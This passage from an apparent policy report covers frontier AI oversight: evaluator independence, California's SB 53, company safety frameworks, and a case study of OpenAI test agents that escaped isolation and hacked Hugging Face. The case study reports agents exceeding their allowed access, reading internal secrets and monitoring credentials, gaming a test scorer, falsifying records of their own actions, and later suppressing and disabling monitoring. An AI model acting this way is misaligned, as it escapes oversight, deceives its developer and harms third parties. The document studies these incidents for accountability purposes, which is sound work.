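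The paper argues that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a problem with relying on auditors instead. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An auditor's verdict would therefore be largely a personal judgment, so Cotra wants the evidence itself published so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

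Cotra works at METR, though the essay gives a personal view, and METR's redacted assessment six weeks later illustrates the concern. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because auditors are most useful for evidence that would be dangerous to publish, and Cotra's argument is strongest for all other evidence. They conflict over who should decide which evidence is too sensitive to publish, a decision the company usually makes at present.

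The paper and the Belfer Center study both favor more formal oversight, but they are not entirely independent, since Casper contributed to both. The paper's other contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out such audits. Some of the proposal's supporters could therefore gain work or influence from it, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Who chooses, pays and can refuse the tester

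#### Choosing the tester

In most of these arrangements, the developer chooses its own evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote the criteria for evaluators and decides who meets them. The criteria include expertise and independence, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

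The developer can also decide what the tester looks at. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that OpenAI set the dates METR could examine in its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face.

#### Paying the tester

METR is funded by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Other testers have commercial interests. Gray Swan, for example, is a business, and one entry it added to its tracker in December appears to cover a model paired with Gray Swan's own product, Cygnet.

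Testers can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. Moving testers into the company's offices could further weaken their independence. Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

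Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, shares the worry about capture. Yet he also told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Testers may have to get close to a company's staff to understand the company, which may then make them reluctant to criticize it.

The November assessment is some evidence against capture, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report after eleven weeks inside the company. But it is only one case, and Anthropic may not have minded the finding much, since its chief executive had been arguing since September that AI was speeding up AI research and that the industry should slow down. A finding that Anthropic had neglected its own security would have been a harder test of METR's independence.

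METR acknowledged in its report on the four-company pilot that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though customers or regulators might want them.

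Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them. The Illinois law lets developers choose and pay their own auditors.

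#### Refusing the tester

A developer can also decline to take part. The companies in METR's pilot could withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after seeing an unfavorable draft. In Dye's model of disclosure, a firm with bad news can likewise stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish it from a firm with no news.

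A company can also offer less than it promised. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-level access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI faces no penalty for the difference.

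### Which of these limits disclosure would ease

A disclosure law could help most with outside findings that companies don't respond to. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It could also require them to list each significant outside finding and what they did about it. The burden would be modest, since the 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center study amount to about four a month for the whole industry. Companies would need time to fix a weakness before describing it in public, and the law would have to define which findings count so that companies didn't have to answer every complaint. Some companies would reply with boilerplate, but others might act on a finding to avoid reporting that they had done nothing.

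Disclosure rules could also require a developer to name everyone it invited to test a model, to state each tester's access, time and payment and the company's rights over publication, and to report any test that ended early. Tests could then no longer end early without readers knowing, and readers could distinguish a tester who found nothing from one who was not allowed to publish. METR's redaction statements show that this is practical, because they already disclose much about the terms of testing without revealing confidential information.

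When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a duty to publish can do little more than make the developer explain what it left out. The developer could instead send the full version to officials in confidence. For METR's assessment, a government office with the unredacted evidence could have judged for itself how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. This would help only if the office had staff who could interpret the evidence.

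A duty to publish doesn't give a tester access to an internal model, the right to interview staff, or independence from the company. Readers who learn that a company chose and paid its tester can discount the results, but they still don't have better ones. To fix this, a law would have to require access and change who appoints the tester, as some bills that call for audits try to do.

More disclosure also would not solve the problem of how to examine a model that recognizes when it is being tested. Publishing test methods and raw evidence might help researchers find a solution sooner, as Cotra hopes, but it might also show developers how to train models that do well on the tests without being safer.

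## The first year of mandatory disclosure

SB 53 doesn't seem to have led any major developer to write its first safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had already published one by December 2025, the month before the law took effect. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the companies the law is most likely to cover. Eight others had promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but hadn't published one, though most of them probably train models below California's computing threshold.

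The law could still change what companies' frameworks contained and the consequences of ignoring them. Over the following year, companies renamed their frameworks, expanded them, or wrote a second one for legal purposes.

### Which documents changed

xAI at first changed little besides the name. xAI (2025) had a *Risk Management Framework*, last updated on August 20, that covered malicious use and loss of control. On December 31, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* covering the same two categories. The openings are almost word for word the same, except that the new one adds the phrase "including catastrophic risks" and a statement that the document complies with California's law. In June 2026 xAI (2026) revised it again, this time following the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

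Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, as a separate document from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from legal requirements.

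The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety promises, considers Anthropic's compliance framework much weaker than its voluntary policy. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's view that the framework defines tiers of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to any particular safeguard when a model reaches one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework didn't apply, because Anthropic had designated the compliance framework, rather than the voluntary policy, as its framework under the law.

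Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. A legal penalty would presumably add to that pressure, which is a reason to keep strict thresholds out of a binding document. A company that wanted to avoid being sued would probably leave them out too.

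OpenAI took the same route on May 28, 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its voluntary Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Two of the leading developers therefore now have one legally enforceable document and another that they describe as going further. One innocent reason is that OpenAI wants a policy that doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds and that it can use to experiment. But this arrangement falls short of making the existing voluntary frameworks binding, which some may have hoped SB 53 would do.

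In April 2026 Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as broader and more rigorous. Meta also published a long report on its new model, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, whereas it had published no risk results with the flagship model that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025. The report disclosed that Muse Spark had probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological capabilities before safeguards.

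| Company | Framework before 2026 | Framework for 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | New name and a compliance statement, then a revision along EU lines |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework | The older policy stays voluntary, and loses its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Separate Frontier Governance Framework | Adds loss of control and manipulation, with much discretion |
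| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Broader, with a detailed report on a new model |

Microsoft issued a new version of its framework in February. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes capability thresholds for advanced autonomy and loss of control as well as for weapons and cyberattacks.

These revisions expanded coverage of loss of control more than any other topic. Anthropic seems to have reduced its commitments to specific action, and OpenAI made few in its new document. Meta is the best example of a company that disclosed much more than before, although it was also launching a new line of models and might have published a fuller report anyway.

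Some of these changes probably have more to do with EU rules than with California's. OpenAI's framework came out almost five months after SB 53 took effect, but about two months before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2. The framework covers harmful manipulation, such as using AI to interfere in an election, which isn't part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI revised its framework in line with the EU Code a month before that date. Companies seem to have prepared for the Commission's new powers, so comparing documents from just before and just after August 2 would understate the EU's influence.

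### The first allegations

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

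OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher reports that the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler didn't either.

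OpenAI had published its interpretation in the model's safety report, so outsiders could contest it within days. But it had not amended the framework before the release. If a company can decide what its rules mean in the same document that announces the model, the rules don't restrain it much.

In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. This looks like a plainer breach than OpenAI's because xAI's rule set a number, but SB 53 wasn't yet in force and critics could only complain. Today, California could sue a large developer that did the same with a covered model and a rule in its legally required framework.

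Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026, though over timing. The company promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On February 12 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model, which would mean people used it for seven days before its card appeared. The higher score alone doesn't prove this, since a mode that spends longer on each question can score higher with the same underlying model.

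### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

The most detailed dispute of the year concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. The document covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets three tiers for each category except manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can often address better by monitoring a model in use than by testing it before release.

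For loss of control, the tiers are roughly these:

1. The model can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and deceives people only in narrow situations where a tester has heavily prompted it to.
2. The model has about the same impact as an expert doing complex, sustained work, and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
3. The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

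OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards had a section that matched any of the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". That framework has no loss-of-control category, so the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had left out the danger it had been warning about. The complaint came two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment.

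OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it published its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and that the newer framework explained how its existing practices corresponded to particular legal requirements.

#### What OpenAI had promised

The wording of OpenAI's framework weakens the complaint about missing tiers. OpenAI committed to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it did not promise in the framework to publish a tier for each model. It wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but it could do that privately.

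OpenAI's "critical" rating for cyberattacks means a model can carry out advanced attacks on its own, and the top cyber tier in the newer framework describes much the same ability. Readers can therefore infer that Astra would almost certainly be in Tier 3, so printing its cyber tier in the card would have told them little.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. Readers can't infer the loss-of-control tier from another rating, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent. SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk at release, and defines that risk to include a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI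 therefore needed to summarize any such assessment of Astra somewhere or, if it made none, would have to explain why its framework describes one.

In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls. It also said the results showed a need for ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning. A court could decide that such tests are the promised "details", but they don't give readers an overall conclusion. A model can circumvent controls less often than its predecessor and still be good enough at hiding to belong in Tier 2.

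Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states a conclusion of this kind, that the model's loss-of-control capabilities were within the company's "moderate or lower" threshold. This gives other researchers a claim to dispute, though it doesn't mean that Meta's tests were better than OpenAI's.

#### Whether officials have acted

Nobody outside the California attorney general's office appears to know whether it has investigated these allegations. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's transparency laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, not over these allegations. Until a court or the attorney general publicly interprets a framework, companies and their critics will have to guess how much an ambiguous promise in one binds the developer.

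### A rule the company wrote

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. A year earlier, the same omissions would only have made OpenAI look careless or evasive. The legal accusation may have drawn more press coverage, and it required OpenAI to defend its compliance in public. But OpenAI had written every rule it allegedly broke. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarized the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

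OpenAI could end the dispute over future models by removing the tiers from its framework and publishing its reasons. If lawyers at other companies decided it was safer to have no tiers, strictly enforcing detailed frameworks while tolerating vague ones would punish the companies that disclosed the most. The fines would hardly matter to OpenAI, since the maximum for three violations is $3 million and Gallagher cites a valuation of $730 billion.

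These allegations also depended on contradictions that outsiders could see. The Midas Project compared a published framework with published system cards and found an omission. If OpenAI had printed "loss of control: Tier 1" in the Astra card without doing any assessment, the card would have looked complete, and probably only an employee or an investigation would have exposed the false statement. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the statute provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

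Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53. They describe the law as a "trust but verify" system, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. So far, though, the state has had to rely heavily on trusting the companies. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

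Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that California faces early in implementation, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The level of detail is directly relevant to the OpenAI dispute. If officials expected every framework to state which assessments a company will publish and in what form, critics could check a system card against that list, and the company would know in advance what to include. The paper also calls on the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, a risk that a company could create through internal use alone.

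Several contributors have since moved to institutions that the report discusses. One now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. One of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving, and few people have the expertise to write about this law in such detail. Still, the group who design, enforce and comply with the law is small.

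### What a securities filing brought out

Some of the year's most informative disclosures came under a much older law, the Securities Act of 1933. It requires a company to file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public in the United States. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in the filing that would matter to someone buying the shares, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

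Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In an amended S-1 on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

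These disclosures made public some of what Charnock and colleagues want developers to reveal about internal deployment. The November statement came five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, so outside testing may also have contributed to it.

A false statement could cost a company far more than it would under SB 53. Suppose a company raises $10 billion by selling shares, which lose 20% of their value when investors learn that the filing omitted a serious safety problem. Investors could claim up to about $2 billion, or 2,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The company could contest how much of the fall the omission caused, but its lawyers would still have good reason to check every sentence.

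Securities law, however, is designed to inform investors. It requires a company to disclose a danger to the public only if that danger could affect its value, for instance through lawsuits or lost sales. Good news about productivity, such as Claude writing 90% of the code, also helps sell shares. Google and Meta had been publicly traded for years by 2025, yet securities law was evidently not enough to make either publish full safety results when it launched its flagship model that year.

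### Why the law's own effect is hard to isolate

It is hard to measure what SB 53 changed because there is no good comparison group for the companies it covers. The law covers nearly all the leading American developers, and the companies it leaves out are mostly smaller or train less capable models, so they have less to disclose. If there were a similar group outside the law, researchers could compare the two. For example, if covered companies' disclosure scores had risen by 15 points in 2026 and the others' by 10, the law's effect would be about 5 points, because the 10-point rise would probably have happened anyway.

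The content of the laws also makes it harder to compare disclosure before and after they took effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with international rules through June 2026, finds that the stricter state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Laws modelled on what companies already do should produce little visible change at first, even if they later stop companies from doing less. Voluntary practice was also developing. Companies had reasons apart from the law to publish more about cyberattacks and loss of control in 2026, because their models' growing capabilities had increased both risks.

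Several mandates also overlapped. A single OpenAI document now addresses both California's and the EU's requirements, and companies revising a framework in mid-2026 could already anticipate New York's and Illinois's laws. Which government deserves the credit matters to a legislature deciding whether to add another law, though it may not matter to the public.

SB 53 may have added the most through its confidential reports on internal deployment and incidents, but researchers who can read only published documents can't confirm this. If those reports led a company to restrict a dangerous model, researchers would not know about what would be the law's biggest success. They also would not know if the reports were perfunctory and nobody at the state office had time to read them.

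### The first official summaries

California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due from January 1, 2027. SB 53 requires a similar report from the attorney general on employees' disclosures under its whistleblower provisions. Both will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

The incident report would be most useful if it gave the number of incidents in each of the four legal categories and the usual time between discovery and reporting. It could also separate developers' reports from the public's, and state how often officials asked for more information or took action. The statute doesn't require this much detail. Anonymity will be hard to preserve in any case, because the law covers so few companies that readers may be able to guess which one reported a given incident.

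OpenAI publicly disclosed in 2026 that its agents had broken out of a test environment. If the state's report listed no case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, either OpenAI had judged that these events fell outside the legal definition, or it had not reported them. Legislators would have reason to ask which, and to reconsider the definition if OpenAI had read it correctly.

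The incident report doesn't have to include anything from the summaries of internal deployment. California could also publish a few totals from those summaries, such as how many companies filed them, how many had assessed the risk of a model evading oversight, and how many had changed their safeguards afterwards. Without such figures, the public won't be able to tell whether the summaries, which are the law's main addition to voluntary practice, are producing useful warnings.

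## A case study: OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, by METR's count. The public learned the facts from Hugging Face, OpenAI, an outside investigator and a state attorney general. SB 53's incident reports seem to have contributed nothing, because the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold.

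### How the facts came out

- Late May: A team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. The public learned of this three months later, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised another alert. On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- July 11: The attack began. It lasted about two and a half days.
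- Mid-July: Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack. OpenAI says that it hadn't known until then. Hugging Face had also gone to the authorities before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.
- July 21: OpenAI (2026) announced the incident publicly and promised a technical report.
- July 27: Hugging Face was asking for the full records of what the agents had done, along with $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.
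- July 29: OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, would study the agents' behaviour. Their team arrived that evening.
- August 5: OpenAI described how the agents had worked together, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.
- August 26: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood published 91 pages the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
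- By September 9: The state had said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.
- September: The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, which it made public in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).
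- November 16: Bonta sued OpenAI.

#### What OpenAI volunteered

OpenAI published a lot that reflected badly on it. Besides the two missed warnings, it disclosed that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the June alert. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

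This is only weak evidence of what OpenAI discloses when nobody else knows. By July 21 the victim and the authorities knew about the attack, so staying silent would have been risky. The warnings in May and June are a better test, since no outsider knew of them, and OpenAI didn't publish them until late August. It may not have been hiding them, since the staff who let the test continue evidently didn't think the June alert was serious and so saw no danger to report.

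#### What the victim and METR could see

Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own systems. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data, but it may have meant only its own customers' data. Finding out why the agents had acted as they did required reading their reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

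METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They concluded from these that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing answers. This corrected Hugging Face's account, and the correction matters for preventing a repeat because locking away the answers wouldn't have removed the motive.

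OpenAI controlled the terms of the investigation. Three investigators spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, and invited them back after they questioned the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and wasn't asked to check it. The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct, the warnings it had in May and June, therefore come almost entirely from OpenAI.

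OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong post of the report, one reader blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The reader suggested that the law should require outside investigations of sufficiently severe incidents, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

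### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has ruled on either figure.

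If both counts are right and cover the same kind of event, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents. They may not cover the same kind, because OpenAI's public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, lists harm to third parties and could properly leave out agents that escaped a test but never left OpenAI's computers. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information on all the incidents the company knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

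OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply doesn't explain the gap between 80 and 27.

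#### The laws behind the suit

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. Both allegations are close to breaches of SB 53's own duties. If those policies also appear in OpenAI's published safety framework, breaking them could violate SB 53 even though the attack wasn't a reportable incident.

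The older laws also let the state seek more than the fines SB 53 provides for. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. The older laws' fines are smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who was misled. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more to the company than either amount.

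The figure of 80, perhaps the most important fact to come out since August, emerged from an investigation that ended in a suit under general law, so California could probably have learned it without SB 53. But the state needed a subpoena to get it, and had reason to ask only after a conspicuous attack.

### Reading SB 53 against the facts

Most parts of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident clearly don't cover these incidents. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but that counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either. The damage also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

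The category for models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. The state's conclusion is easier to dispute for this category.

METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, they had succeeded in places, on a small scale. The law would exempt a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack software. However, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer which grades a test isn't a safety control or a form of monitoring.

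Even if it is, the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack involved two kinds of conduct that the statute associates with catastrophe: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The actual damage was some stolen code and five datasets, and an official judging by that damage would say the incident fell far short of the threshold. But the statute refers to risk, which need not have turned into harm, so an official could reach the opposite conclusion by considering what the same agents might have done to a hospital network or a power company. The state's reading is reasonable, but the statute's wording doesn't require it.

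A later disclosure fits the category better because it involved ordinary internal use and concerned the monitoring itself. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents actually did this by deceiving OpenAI, the only remaining question would be catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have filed a confidential report about this with the state, but the public would have no way of knowing.

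State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

### What other rules would have required

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Does it cover the attack? | Who gets the report, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
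| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027 | Probably not | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, but not yet enforceable by the Commission | Disputed | The EU's AI Office, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| OpenAI's amendments to SB 53 | Proposed in August | Yes | The Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if the present procedure applied |

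#### New York

The RAISE Act's shorter deadline probably wouldn't have helped, because the act shares most of California's definitions. But New York's new office could close the gap by issuing a rule, without new legislation.

Slow reporting wasn't the main problem with the attack. OpenAI can't have discovered it before July 11, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 26 at the earliest, five days after the company announced it publicly. A 72-hour deadline might have got a report to officials a few days before the announcement, depending on when Hugging Face called.

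Reporting deadlines would have mattered much more for the earlier warnings. If the law had covered any escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt, and the deadline had been counted from the June 27 alert, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by June 30, eleven days before the attack. California's 15-day rule would have required one by July 12, when the attack was already under way.

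A report on June 30 might well not have prevented anything. None of the state offices could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, and nobody knew yet that Hugging Face would be the target. A reporting requirement would more likely have helped by changing decisions inside the company. If OpenAI had been required to report an escape to a government office within three days, on-call staff would probably have passed the alert to lawyers and executives, who might have been less willing to let the test run.

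#### OpenAI's own proposal

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, becoming the first major lab to call for changes to it. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company would limit these incidents to conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protections against models that get around a company's internal security.

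The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets this definition, which doesn't require anyone to be injured. The monitoring duty might have been even more useful, because it would have given OpenAI a better chance of detecting the attack before Hugging Face did. But the definition is closely tailored to this one event. The agents' escape in May, when they got past OpenAI's own barriers to reach the internet, wouldn't count as a serious incident unless they also threatened someone else's confidential information. The theft of OpenAI's own secrets wouldn't count either.

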